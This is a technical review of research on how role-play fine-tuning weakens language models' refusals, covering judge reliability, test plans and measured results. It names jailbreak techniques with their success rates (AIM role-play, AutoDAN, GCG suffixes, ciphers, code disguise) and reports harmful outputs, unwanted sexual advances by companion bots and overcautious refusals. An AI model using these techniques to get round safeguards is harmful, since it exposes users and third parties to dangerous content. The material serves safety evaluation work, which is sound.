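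Testing a model on the same prompts before and after training makes it possible to detect smaller changes than these intervals would allow. Suppose refusals fall from 390 to 364 of 520, a drop of 5 points. If each version answered a separate set of prompts, the interval on the difference would be about 5.4 points either way, and the drop could be chance. If both answered the same prompts, and 34 went from refused to answered while 8 went the other way, the interval would be about 2.4 points either way, and the drop would be unlikely to be chance. The usual check is McNemar's test, which compares those two counts.

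### Choosing a judge

A judge has to label each answer as a refusal or as compliance. The simplest judge is keyword matching, which searches for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". It is likely to mislabel answers given in character. A model playing HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, could use his catchphrase, "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that", and be counted as refusing even if it then answers in full. A model playing a smuggler could refuse with "Not in my shop" and be counted as complying, because the phrase contains none of the keywords.

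Xie and colleagues avoided this problem by classifying answers by their content. An answer counts as compliance if it contains material that directly helps with the request, even after a disclaimer. Everything else counts as a refusal, including "Sure, here you go" followed by nothing useful. Six of the researchers labelled 7,040 answers this way, and the team compared automatic judges with the human labels on 4,400 of them.

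The researchers measured each automated judge's agreement with human labels using Cohen's kappa, κ = (a − c)/(1 − c), where a is the share of answers on which the two agree and c is the share on which they would agree by chance. A κ of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Keyword matching scored 0.37, WildGuard (a small open classifier) 0.61, and GPT-4o 0.79. Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, reached 0.81 after fine-tuning on 2,640 human labels. If each judge found about as many refusals as the human labelers did, keyword matching would have agreed with them on roughly 73% of answers and the fine-tuned Mistral-7B on roughly 92%. Larger judges were only slightly more accurate. Some smaller judges declined to label answers because the material contained an unsafe request, as Llama-3-8B often did.

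Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, compared keyword matching with WildGuard on 71,926 answers from 74 models. Keyword matching labelled 43.3% of the answers as refusals and WildGuard 35.0%. Keyword matching alone found a refusal in 11,898 answers and WildGuard alone in 5,910, so the two methods labelled about a quarter of the answers differently. The gap between their totals is only 8.3 points because many of these differences cancelled out.

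However, only ten of the 74 were models as released, and the others were stripped versions of them. The two rates were close on the ten originals, at 82.8% and 80.2%. Most of the gap came from long answers with a warning or disclaimer near the end, and when Young applied the keywords only to the first 100 tokens, the keyword rate fell to 36.6%. Young had no human labels, so the comparison can't show which judge was right. But it suggests that a judge that works on a base model may become unreliable once training changes how the model writes, as role-play training is meant to do.

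Language-model judges also vary in how closely they match human labels. Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025), in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, had two people label 20 systems' answers to ten prompts, and the two agreed on 195 of the 200 answers. The correlation between a judge's refusal counts and the human counts was about 0.98 for GPT-5, 0.79 for the open-weight model GLM-4 and 0.75 for keyword matching, and it was negative for another open judge. The 0.98 probably overstates GPT-5's accuracy somewhat, because ten prompts is a small sample and a judge can match the human totals while mislabeling individual answers.

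Keyword matching overcounted refusals because it matched stock disclaimers in harmless answers. Smaller models often undercounted them because they missed refusals that were indirect or mixed with partial help. Models also classified their own answers poorly. GLM-4 and the small model SmolLM2 labelled nearly all of their own family's answers to harmful prompts as refusals, including some that GPT-5 did not, so a role-play model should not be used to classify its own answers.

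### Evasions and partial answers

Labeling answers only as "refusal" or "compliance" hides differences that matter in fiction. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) developed a more detailed scheme and applied it to 16 models' 3,200 answers to 200 harmful prompts, most of them from SORRY-Bench. They first sorted answers by what the model delivered, regardless of what it said it would do. Models complied fully in 17% of cases and partially in 4%, and in 77% they wrote an answer that did not comply. A provider's filter had blocked most of the remaining requests. Under this scheme, the "performative refusals" that Lai found in DeepSeek-V3 would count as full or partial compliance.

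Li and colleagues then divided the non-compliant answers into explicit and implicit refusals. Explicit refusals, in which the model says directly that it won't do what the user asked, made up 90%. In the other 10%, the reader has to infer the refusal, for instance because the model treats the request as a different, harmless one without saying so. In 39% of non-compliant answers, the model also supplied a safer alternative.

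These were ordinary assistants. A model in character probably evades more often, because a flat refusal spoils the scene and the character can change the subject instead. An evasion is safe if it reveals nothing harmful. It is still worth counting separately, because the user may not realise that the model has declined and may keep pushing, and a judge that checks only for open refusals will score it as a failure.

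GPT-5.5 did fairly well at sorting answers into full, partial and non-compliance, matching the agreed human label on 95 of 100. It was less reliable at spotting safer substitutes, with 83% accuracy. Another option is to label harmful content, refusal and compliance with the harmful request separately, as *Granite Guardian* (2024) does. A judge can then record an evasion as neither a refusal nor a harmful answer. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) scores each answer's safety and then, if it is safe, its helpfulness. It reports results for erotic and hateful content separately.

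### Beyond single questions

Most benchmarks consist of single, direct requests, which are a poor test of role-play compliance. Xie and colleagues reworded their 440 prompts in 20 ways, including as role-play. Mistral-7B-Instruct answered 67% of the plain requests and 97% of the role-play versions. The rate rose from 35% to 43% for Llama-3-70B-Instruct and fell from 22% to 18% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Testing only the plain requests would have been about right for the smaller Llama but would have badly overstated how safe Mistral was as a character model.

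Conversation length matters too. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (*Persistent Personas?*, 2025) used system prompts to give seven models eight characters each, including HAL 9000 and Michael Scott from *The Office*. They generated conversations of more than 100 rounds, some of them interviews with the character and others everyday requests for recipes or travel plans. They then cut each conversation at ten evenly spaced points, from no history to the full length, and added an XSTest question at each cut. This let them measure the effect of a long conversation without generating a new one for every question.

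At the start of conversations, models playing a character answered more harmful prompts and refused more harmless ones than the same models without a character. As the conversations went on, they refused more harmful prompts and drifted back towards their ordinary behaviour. They also refused more harmless prompts over time in the interviews, but not in the everyday conversations. Gemma 3, playing the witch Mary Sibley, helped to stage a massacre for a television show at the start but refused the same request after 102 rounds.

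The characters faded over these long conversations, so part of the gain in safety came from models that had stopped playing their part. A character may not fade in the same way in a model fine-tuned to play it, because training has changed the model's default behaviour. The conversations were also harmless, and nobody in them led the story step by step towards forbidden content, as a real user might.

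The study also shows how evasive answers can distort refusal scores. Its judge agreed almost perfectly with a person (κ = 0.96 on 50 answers), but both counted only explicit refusals. When a small Gemma model playing Michael Scott was asked about sniping a politician, it interpreted "sniping" as exposing him and gave advice on that. This counted as a failure to refuse, although the answer was harmless. Some of the characters' apparent compliance with harmful requests may therefore have been comic evasion.

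### A minimum test plan

1. Before training, write 100 prompts that the model must decline and 100 similar ones that it may answer for each row of the content line. Existing benchmarks can supply many of them. For the row on sexual content involving minors, the permitted prompts are ordinary stories about families and schools. Take legal advice before testing that row, since a failure could produce illegal text.
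2. Keep all of these prompts out of the training data. Decide in advance how large a drop in refusal, or rise in over-refusal, would stop the release.
3. Run every prompt on the base model and the trained model, each with and without a character. For the six rows in the sample content line, that makes 4,800 answers. Use the model's correct chat format, because Xie and colleagues found that leaving out the markers around the user's message raised the answer rates of Llama 2 and Gemma by 7 to 30 points.
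4. Repeat the harmful prompts as requests within a scene, and repeat some of them after a long role-play conversation, including one that moves gradually towards the forbidden subject. A character that passes when a prompt sets it can still fail when someone sets it inside the model's activations, so these tests cover only part of the risk.
5. Ask 200 factual questions for the sycophancy score, with both controls.
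6. Have a separate model label each answer as full compliance, partial compliance, open refusal or evasion. Two people should label about 200 of the same answers, half of them in character, without seeing the model's labels. If κ between the judge and the people is well below 0.8, revise the judge's instructions or fine-tune it on human labels. With a small fine-tuned judge as fast as the one Xie and colleagues used, labelling all 4,800 answers takes about two minutes.
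7. Report each row separately, with the number of prompts, the interval, and how many prompts changed in each direction after training. Read every harmful answer in the rows where the model must never comply, because a single one there matters more than a few points on the average.

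## How role-play training changes refusal

The most direct test of whether role-play training weakens refusal comes from Zhao and colleagues. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct separately on each of the 95 English characters in RoleBench, then gave the original model and every character model the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench. The original refused 98.46% of them. The character models refused 74.78% on average, a fall of 23.7 percentage points. (The paper's figure of 24.05% is the relative fall.) The original failed to refuse 8 requests, and the average character model failed to refuse 131.

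The training that raised the average role-play score to 27.3 used little data. RoleBench has roughly 1,700 examples per character, and each model was trained on its examples once.

### Ten characters, three models

The researchers then picked ten characters at random for closer study: four with mostly good personalities, four with mostly bad ones and two who were hard to classify. They added two more base models and two more prompt sets, and trained each model both by updating all its weights and by using a low-rank adapter. The table shows the average refusal rate across AdvBench, HEx-PHI and BeaverTails.

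| Model | Before training | After training all weights | After training an adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 95.06% | 72.97% | 83.32% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 94.31% | 81.31% | 82.96% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 98.10% | 91.44% | 85.69% |

All three models refused less after either kind of training. With full training, Llama's refusals fell by 22.1 points on each of the three prompt sets, so the drop isn't specific to one benchmark. Gemma lost the least in the middle column (6.7 points), but it lost 12.4 points with an adapter, slightly more than the other two, so these results are a poor guide to which base model keeps its refusals best. On Llama, the adapter halved the loss of refusals compared with full training and gave a slightly higher role-play score (27.62 against 26.62).

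Ordinary role-play training on the ten characters lowered Llama's refusal rate on BeaverTails from 91.4% to 69.3%. A system prompt written to weaken refusals lowered it only slightly further. When Zhao and colleagues told Llama without this training to play a flattering, dishonest character and ignore moral and legal constraints, its refusal rate fell to 63.3%.

A fall in refusals does not necessarily mean a rise in dangerous answers, because the judge, GPT-4o, only assessed whether an answer explicitly rejected the question. One test question was what would happen if the user gave his mother bleach to drink. The original Llama warned that it could kill her and described the injuries. The version trained as Gaston, the vain hunter in Disney's *Beauty and the Beast*, answered with laughter and a boast that no one drinks like Gaston. Neither answer explicitly rejects the question or helps anyone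 commit a crime, although the warning is a good answer and the joke is a bad one.

Other answers were worse. When asked about making ammunition for a home-printed gun, the original Llama declined, but the version trained to play Stephen Hawking gave advice on materials. It answered in the voice of an ordinary assistant, so the training can weaken a refusal even when the model doesn't sound like the character.

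### Differences between characters

Refusal rates varied widely between characters. The model trained as Freddy Krueger, the murderer in *A Nightmare on Elm Street*, refused only 23.5% of harmful requests, while the models trained as Gaston and Hawking refused 44.7% and 88.9%. The highest reported rate was 94.0%, for Queen Catherine, whom the researchers describe as a shrewd but compassionate ruler.

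The paper doesn't identify the model or prompt set behind these four rates, but the percentages fit only the BeaverTails sample of about 1,000 prompts. Before training, Llama refused 91.4% of that sample and Qwen2.5 refused 91.9%. The Queen Catherine version refused at least as often as the original, whichever of the two models was used.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that role-play training weakens refusal more when the character is more villainous. The contrast between Freddy Krueger and Queen Catherine is too large to be chance, but ten characters are few for a general rule, and the researchers acknowledge that some of their labels may be wrong. It is also unclear which of a villain's traits cause the effect. SaRFT, their method for safer role-play training, includes scoring each training example for risk. It flagged about 40% of Freddy Krueger's examples and 41% of Gaston's, compared with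 27% of Queen Catherine's and 20% of Hawking's. Gaston's flagged examples tended to be ruder and more exaggerated than his others. A rude hero might therefore be riskier to train on than a polite murderer, but these ten characters are not enough to tell.

### Adversarial prompts

The researchers also tested requests disguised in five ways to get past a model's refusals. They used 100 AdvBench requests for each disguise except GCG, which had 50. The table gives refusal rates before and after full training.

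| Attack | Llama-3 | Qwen2.5 | Gemma-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM: asks the model to play an amoral schemer | 100% → 53.2% | 92% → 68.2% | 6% → 7.5% |
| AutoDAN: wraps the request in readable, machine-written text | 100% → 29.9% | 47% → 65.7% | 31% → 12.2% |
| GCG: adds a string of machine-chosen tokens | 90% → 56.6% | 88% → 75.8% | 90% → 71.8% |
| Cipher: encodes the request | 75% → 48.8% | 0% → 20.0% | 25% → 77.5% |
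| CodeChameleon: hides the request in a coding task | 29% → 42.0% | 1% → 7.0% | 0% → 0.7% |
| Average | 78.8% → 46.1% | 45.6% → 47.3% | 30.4% → 33.9% |

(The paper prints 35.94% for Gemma's final average, but its five rates average 33.94%.)

Llama's resistance fell sharply, while the averages for the other two rose slightly. Zhao and colleagues suggest that role-play training made models worse at reading encoded text, so they could no longer understand the disguised requests. If so, the improvement comes from a loss of ability and might disappear in a role-play model that kept its other skills.

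This explanation fits Gemma well, because Gemma's whole improvement comes from Cipher. On the other four attacks, its average refusal rate fell from 31.8% to 23.1%. But the explanation doesn't show why Qwen2.5 refused more AutoDAN prompts, which are in readable English, or why Llama refused fewer encoded prompts. The pattern also changes with the training method. With adapters, Llama's average fell only to 73.3%, Qwen2.5's rose to 52.3% and Gemma's fell to 26.0%.

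AIM is the most relevant attack for a character model because it is a role-play request. The original Llama refused all 100 AIM prompts, while the character versions refused about half. Learning to play one character may make a model more likely to play another.

### Harmless data can also weaken refusal

Zhao and colleagues did not train a comparison model on the same amount of ordinary data, so they cannot rule out that some of the fall was a side effect of fine-tuning in general.

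In 2023, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* reported that Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo became more harmful after training on common, harmless instruction data. Ten examples that taught the models to put obedience first had a far larger effect, though none was openly harmful. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) found a similar loss of safety in Llama-2 and Mistral after training on maths problems, code or the labelling of film reviews. According to earlier work cited in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), 100 harmless examples can be enough to severely weaken a model's safety.

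Only some harmless data has this effect. *DataShield* (2026) ranked harmless examples by how far they pushed a model's internal activity towards compliance. Training on the 1,000 highest-ranked examples made models less safe, while training on the 1,000 lowest-ranked made them safer than before.

Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, compared fine-tuning on four sets of emotional conversations, each with 1,431 examples. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 40% of 300 harmful requests. It answered 75% after training on EmpatheticDialogues, 55% after training on emotional support conversations, and 36% after training on conversations in which the users were blunt and sceptical. This last set also lowered the rate in the other three models tested. The training settings were the same for every set, so the content must have made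 the difference.

Cheung and Yang used keyword matching to judge responses, so the individual percentages are less reliable than the contrast between them. Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge and found that the same Qwen model, without role-play training, refused 92% of the prompts in HEx-PHI, a set built in much the same way.

### How much of the fall is due to persona data?

The differences between characters are the best evidence that persona data itself affects refusal. All ten character models had the same training settings, so a side effect of fine-tuning that didn't depend on content should have weakened refusal by about the same amount in each. Refusal seems not to have dropped at all in the Queen Catherine model, while the Freddy Krueger model ended up 70 points lower. Ordinary training may still weaken refusal, and Queen Catherine's examples may have happened to offset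 that.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) come closest to providing a control in *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs*. They trained adapters for the same Llama-3-8B-Instruct on four harmless datasets, then counted unsafe answers to 5,000 plain harmful questions and 5,000 adversarial ones.

| Training data | Unsafe answers, plain questions | Unsafe answers, adversarial questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4% | 36.7% |
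| Questions about Singapore | 4.1% | 29.0% |
| Science and maths | 3.7% | 57.3% |
| Python code | 4.3% | 73.4% |
| Medical questions | 15.3% | 95.8% |

These datasets have between about 18,600 and 26,400 examples, at least ten times as many as RoleBench has for one character, and the models trained on them for three epochs instead of one. Even so, three of the four barely changed refusal of direct requests. An adapter trained on a much smaller set of persona data lowered the same model's refusal rate by 11.7 points. This suggests that persona data reduces refusal of direct requests more per example than most ordinary data does, though ordinary data can be just as damaging under adversarial prompts.

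The comparison is rough because the two teams measured different things. Li and colleagues counted unsafe answers, so they might not have counted Gaston's joke about bleach. Zhao and colleagues counted every answer that was not an explicit refusal.

A proper control would train the same model on the same questions for the same number of steps, but with ordinary answers instead of the character's. The amount of training should match because *Objective Matters* (2026) found that fine-tuned models' personalities drifted little after small or moderate amounts of training, and that the amount of training and the training objective affected this drift more than the subject of the data did. This control should not be hard to run, since RoleBench already includes ordinary answers to its general questions.

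The form of the training data may matter as well as the character in it. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied models that begin to behave harmfully in general after training on a narrow subject. Synthetic questions and answers made from web documents about villains and domination reliably caused this, but the original human-written documents did not. The study measured general misbehaviour rather than refusal. However, persona data usually has the same question-and-answer form, so training on a villain's dialogue may be riskier than training on a novel about him.

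### Role-play wording in training prompts

The medical dataset, the exception in the table above, is the only one of the four whose prompts assign the model a role. Each prompt tells the model to answer truthfully as a medical professional. When Li and colleagues removed this instruction and retrained Llama, the rate of unsafe answers fell from 95.8% to 77.3% on adversarial questions, but only from 15.3% to 13.9% on plain ones. When they added a line to the Singapore data telling the model that it was a tourist guide, the rate rose to 35.8% on adversarial questions and 5.4% on plain ones.

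Putting a mild, respectable role in the prompt had a small effect on plain questions and sometimes a larger one on adversarial questions. Adding a role this way is a much weaker change than using persona data, because the answers stayed the same and none were written in the voice of a doctor or a guide.

Two other features of the data had larger effects, and both are relevant to role-play: formatting and the presence of phrases such as "as an AI". When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the medical answers as itemised lists, Llama's unsafe answers to plain questions fell from 15.3% to 4.5%. GPT-4 had written the Singapore answers, so about 15% of them contained phrases such as "as an AI". Rewriting these answers as plain paragraphs did not increase unsafe answers to plain questions as long as the phrases stayed in. Without them, the rate of unsafe answers rose from 3.1% to 39.3%,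 and adding the tourist-guide line raised it to 64.2%.

Persona data usually has neither protection. Characters talk in loose prose, and saying that they are language models would break the scene. The role-play prompt that Zhao and colleagues used tells the model not to reveal that it is an AI. Some of the loss of refusals could therefore come from what persona data leaves out, which would affect kind characters as well as villains.

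Both features warrant caution. The phrases about being an AI often came with an apology for not being able to answer, so removing them also removed examples of refusals. On formatting, *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes earlier work by other researchers with a different result, in which lists, bullet points and mathematical formats tended to do the most damage.

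The effects also differ by model, so a builder can't assume that a change that protects Llama will protect another model. With the AI phrases removed, the tourist-guide line lowered Mistral's rate of unsafe answers to plain questions from 38.0% to 32.8% but barely changed Qwen2's.

### A role-play model that refused more

Role-play training doesn't always weaken refusal. The *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026), from a games lab at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, describes training Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B to play characters from the world of a novel. Claude 3.7 Sonnet played 25 characters, and a smaller model played users who were sometimes uncooperative or tried to attack or trick the character. The lab then trained all the weights of both Qwen models on these dialogues.

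| Test | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Declines sexual requests | 95.2% → 97.9% | 91.0% → 97.2% |
| Avoids political topics | 82.0% → 97.7% | 63.9% → 93.2% |
| Resists attempts to break the role | 42.5% → 73.5% | 31.5% → 70.9% |

The scores remained well above the starting point after the later stages of training. The most likely reason is that the dialogues showed characters turning down bad requests, which RoleBench was not designed to do. The 8B model refused more after this training even though it forgot other things, with its score on a test of calling software tools falling from 24.8 to 12.5, so general forgetting can't fully explain lost refusals either.

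These tests differ from the ones Zhao and colleagues used, and they reward caution. A character who avoids all politics scores well even when the question is harmless, and the report includes no test of over-refusal. The teacher model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, may also have passed on some excess caution, since it was the model that refused to watch the sunset in Lai's experiment.

Still, the result agrees with *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026), which trained a model to play a deliberately safe role as a defence against disguised requests. The character's behaviour in the training examples seems to matter more than role-play itself.

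### Larger and newer models

As far as is known, no one has repeated the 95-character measurement on a larger model or on one that reasons at length before answering. Zhao and colleagues tested three models, all from 2024 and with at most 9 billion parameters, and they list size as a limitation. A larger model might retain more of its refusals because it can learn a character's voice with smaller changes to its behaviour, or it might learn a villain's attitudes more thoroughly.

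*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* cites evidence that training on long chains of reasoning can increase safety risks even more than ordinary fine-tuning does. Adding role-play training might reduce a reasoning model's safety further, or the model might use its reasoning to detect a real request for harm within a story.

Newer base models may also need less role-play training. The Kuaishou lab repeated its experiments on Qwen3.5-9B and found no stable improvement, because that model already played characters consistently. A developer using such a model could write a system prompt instead of fine-tuning it.

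The data and tests also limit the findings. All 95 characters came from one dataset, and language models wrote most of its examples, so the results show little about training on novels or users' chat logs. The test requests were mostly about general harms such as crime and weapons, and the results include no separate rates for sexual content or harassment. The researchers also did not report how often the character models refused harmless requests, so it is unclear whether the training made them less cautious about everything or specifically worse at recognising harm.

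## Sexual and abusive content after role-play training

Most of the evidence that role-play training weakens refusal comes from scores that combine many kinds of harm. For instance, after Zhao and colleagues trained all of Llama-3's weights on a character, the model failed to refuse about 88 of the 330 HEx-PHI prompts on average. Those could have included all 30 adult-content prompts or none.

General-purpose models guard against some kinds of harmful content more than others. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026), nine of them had an average risk score of 4.8 for graphic violence, between 3.0 and 3.5 for sexual content, and 0.9 for hate. Role-play training starts from these uneven protections and may not weaken them all equally.

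"Sexual and abusive content" covers three failures, and a model can have one without the others. It may write lawful adult content that the builder has forbidden, such as an explicit love scene in a general storytelling app. It may insult or sexually pressure a user who did nothing to invite it. Or it may produce content that no builder can allow, such as sexual material involving a minor.

### Adult content that the builder has forbidden

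The only known figures on how often models refuse sexual requests before and after role-play training come from the Kuaishou lab. Its two Qwen3 models refused slightly more of these requests after training on dialogues in which characters turned down bad requests. This is weak evidence of how persona data without such examples would affect refusals. No published study appears to report comparable figures for models trained on RoleBench or on users' chat logs.

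In *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*, Wei, Zhang and Tyson (2026) instead tested finished products, choosing 16 popular services where users create characters and talk to them, including Character.AI and JanitorAI. On each service, they divided 5,000 harmful questions among the 100 most popular characters, then repeated the test with 100 characters picked at random. A classifier rated every answer from 1 to 5 for harm, and a rating of 3 or more counted as unsafe.

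The characters gave unsafe answers to 65.1% of the questions on average, compared with 17.7% for ten general-purpose models. Rates ranged from just under 39% to about 80% across the services, and none of the general-purpose models reached 25%. When characters answered safely, they seldom refused outright.

Some services separate characters that may write adult content from those that may not. On questions about adult content, Wei and colleagues scored only the characters that were not supposed to write it. These failed 46% of the time on average, a lower rate than the same services' average across all subjects. The 46% figure is the closest published measure of how often a role-play product breaks its own rule on adult content.

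The study doesn't show how much of this is due to role-play training, because it has no scores for the same models before training. Many of these services fine-tune an existing model, but they also add prompts and filters, and some don't reveal which model they use. The study used the benchmark's harder questions, so 46% isn't the rate to expect in ordinary conversation.

Permitting adult content may be linked to other failures. Nine of the services had both adult and non-adult characters, and on all nine the adult characters gave more unsafe answers. The difference was statistically significant on five. Wei and colleagues did not count adult content against the adult characters, so the extra failures were on other subjects. They suggest that optimising a product for adult content may unintentionally weaken its other safeguards. It is also possible that people who create adult characters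 tend to make them crueller or more reckless. Either way, a builder who trains a model to write adult fiction should retest it on every other category of content.

### Villain dialogue and offensive content

One controlled experiment has tested how the choice of characters affects abusive content. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Darkness*, labelled 21 of the 95 RoleBench characters as villains, including Freddy Krueger, Gaston and HAL 9000. They then trained Llama-3-8B on six mixes in which villains supplied 0%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% or 50% of the dialogue. Every mix had 25,458 examples, and the average length of questions and answers hardly varied, so differences in the amount of training can't explain the results. If each character has about the same number of examples, RoleBench as a whole is about 22% villain dialogue.

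As the share of villain dialogue rose, the model's scores on offensiveness and bias fell steadily, while its scores for knowing the character's background and matching their style improved. Tang and colleagues show these trends only in a chart, so the exact size of the changes is unclear.

The safety scores came from SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test. An offensiveness question might quote a remark and ask whether it is insulting. This tests whether the model can recognise an insult, but a model that does so perfectly could still write insults on request. The experiment therefore suggests that villain dialogue changes what a model treats as offensive, but it doesn't measure how offensive the model's own writing becomes. None of SafetyBench's seven categories is specifically about sexual content.

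It's also unclear how much refusal training the model had before role-play training. Tang and colleagues call their model Llama-3-8B, while Zhao and colleagues used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the version trained as an assistant. If Tang and colleagues started from the pretrained version, it refused few requests to begin with, so the experiment shows what a model learns from villain characters rather than how it loses refusals.

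The same paper reports a trade-off between safety and role-play in nine general models, but this evidence is weaker. The researchers converted each model's safety score S and role-play score U into two shares:

P_S = e^S / (e^S + e^U) and P_U = e^U / (e^S + e^U).

These shares add up to 1, so one has to fall when the other rises, even if safety doesn't make a model worse at role-play. The villain experiment avoids this problem because it tracks each score separately.

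### Risk coupling

Tang and colleagues argue that villain characters are most dangerous when the user's question fits their story. They call this risk coupling, meaning that the question and the character together are more likely to produce an unsafe answer than either is alone. In their main example, a user asks a model playing the Joker something closely related to the character's background, and the model explains how to make a bomb as part of the plot.

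To measure coupling, the researchers had GPT-4 write typical confrontations for each villain, such as an accusation from one of his victims. They then calculated how close a new question was to these examples, using a score based on

G(r, x) = (1/n) · Σ cos(E(r + x), E(r + aᵢ)).

r is the villain's description, x is the user's question, and a₁ to aₙ are the confrontations GPT-4 wrote. E is a model that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the cosine is close to 1 when two texts have similar meanings. A high G means the question resembles the confrontations.

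G measures how well a question fits the story, not how dangerous it is. Asking the Joker whether he feels remorse fits his story very well, but he can answer without harming anyone. The researchers support their idea mostly with examples. In one, a user asked Hannibal Lecter for details of his crimes, and a model with ordinary role-play training described his methods in a way they judged unsafe. A stronger test would ask the same villain equally harmful questions that differ only in how well they fit his story.

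If risk coupling is real, standard benchmarks may underestimate how dangerous a villain character is. Zhao and colleagues gave the same 520 AdvBench requests to every character, and many of these would have had nothing to do with the character's story. Builders should therefore write some test prompts for each dark character, such as requests about getting goods through customs for a smuggler or requests about poisons for a poisoner.

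### Toxicity after ordinary fine-tuning

Earlier work shows that a model can become more abusive without villain characters in its training data. In *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) tested six small open-weight models with 2,400 prompts. About 1,000 of these were severely toxic openings for the model to continue, and 400 concerned race, age, gender or religion. They then trained an adapter for each model on Dolly, a set of 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers, and repeated the test. The table shows how often the models wrote toxic text.

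| Model | Pretrained | Chat version as released | After training on Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | Not public | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Not public | 3.9% | 6.4% |

Fine-tuning on Dolly raised the rate of toxic output in every model except Llama-2, where the change was too small to be meaningful. In Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2-2B, it undid most of the improvement from the developers' own training. Gemma-2B became more toxic than its pretrained version, so forgetting the safety training can't fully explain the increase.

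The classifier was designed to detect abuse aimed at group characteristics such as religion or sexual orientation, not sexual content or insults aimed at one person. It was applied to only the first 50 tokens of each answer. The results are useful evidence about hateful speech, but they don't show whether a companion would start to insult its user.

Refusal and toxicity can also change by very different amounts. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that three Llama-3.1-8B models trained on Dolly, differing only in random seed, complied with 34%, 44% and 58% of harmful requests. Hawkins and colleagues found toxic text in only 7.3% of answers from a Llama-3.1-8B model trained on the same data. The prompts were different, so these figures aren't directly comparable, but a builder who measured only toxicity could miss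 a large loss of refusals. The three runs also varied enough that testing a single model could give a misleading picture of a training method.

Hawkins and colleagues found toxic text in 0.6% of answers from Gemma-2-2B and 0.8% of answers from a version with its refusals removed, so removing refusals made little difference to how abusive Gemma was when nobody asked it for abuse. The rate rose more for Llama-2, from 6.3% to 10.0% in an "uncensored" version. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) recommends reporting refusal rates and scoring the content of answers separately, because a model may refuse less often but write safer answers, or refuse as often but write worse ones.

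### Abuse and sexual pressure aimed at the user

No published study appears to have measured how often an open-weight model abuses or sexually pressures its user before and after role-play training. The available evidence comes from closed models, commercial products and users' complaints.

In one example from *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, GPT-4o-mini, a closed OpenAI model, produced a death threat and a sexual insult about the user's body after training on Dolly. The researchers did not see this from the original model. However, the test used unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench, so some of the prompts may have asked for abuse.

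Wei and colleagues found signs of unrequested abuse. Among unsafe answers whose type of harm differed from the subject of the question, toxic content made up 7.7% on the character services and 3.2% in the general models. For example, a character asked about fraud might have responded with hateful remarks. All of the questions were harmful, though, and the abuse was not necessarily directed at the user.

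*Beyond Her* (Deng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of how often these subjects come up in ordinary conversations. For seven days, 102 adults talked to recreations of popular Character.AI characters on a service built for the study. The characters ran on GPT-4.1 with a prompt for each one and no role-play fine-tuning. An automatic filter checked all 17,305 exchanges, and two researchers reviewed the ones it flagged.

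| Type of content | Flagged exchanges | Share of all exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | 1,658 | 9.6% |
| Harassment | 1,153 | 6.7% |
| Self-harm | 70 | 0.4% |
| Sexual content | 23 | 0.1% |
| Hate | 8 | Less than 0.1% |

The flagged content in each exchange could be in either the user's message or the character's answer, so these numbers don't show how often a character mistreated a user. One published example of "harassment" is a joke about rich "fat cats" that a user shared with Miles Morales, a version of Spider-Man. In the example of sexual content, the character turned the user down with a joke. The model generally refused sexual and hateful requests while staying in character, but went along with violence and harassment.

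Deng and colleagues did not count these exchanges by character type, so the study can't show whether romantic companions cause more sexual content than mentors do. They compared character types only by changes in users' mood. Mentors and supportive friends improved mood in every group of users. Romantic companions slightly lowered mood among the users with the most depression, loneliness and anxiety, although that change could be due to chance.

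The researchers also interviewed 16 people about the commercial services they already used. One said that companions sometimes became "too sexual or suggestive when I was not looking for that". Another said a character's unexpected behaviour had made him uncomfortable.

Many users of Replika have made similar complaints. Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced sexual harassment*, started with 154,315 reviews of the app posted between 2017 and 2023. They kept the 35,105 negative reviews of suitable length, used GPT-3.5 to pick out possible complaints of sexual harassment, and checked its choices by hand, which left 800 reviews. In 177 of them, users described sexual behaviour that persisted, often after they had objected. Another 106 mentioned unwanted photos or photo requests from the chatbot, and 85 said that attempts to correct or control its behaviour had failed.

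The 800 reviews are about 0.5% of the original total, but this is not a rate of harassment, because most people who have a bad experience never write a review and the researchers discarded long reviews to save money. Namvarpour and colleagues also can't say what caused the behaviour. In 93 reviews, users complained about seductive marketing, which suggests that some of the behaviour came from the company's business decisions rather than from the model's training. The reviews do show that the problem is real and that it sometimes continued after a user said no.

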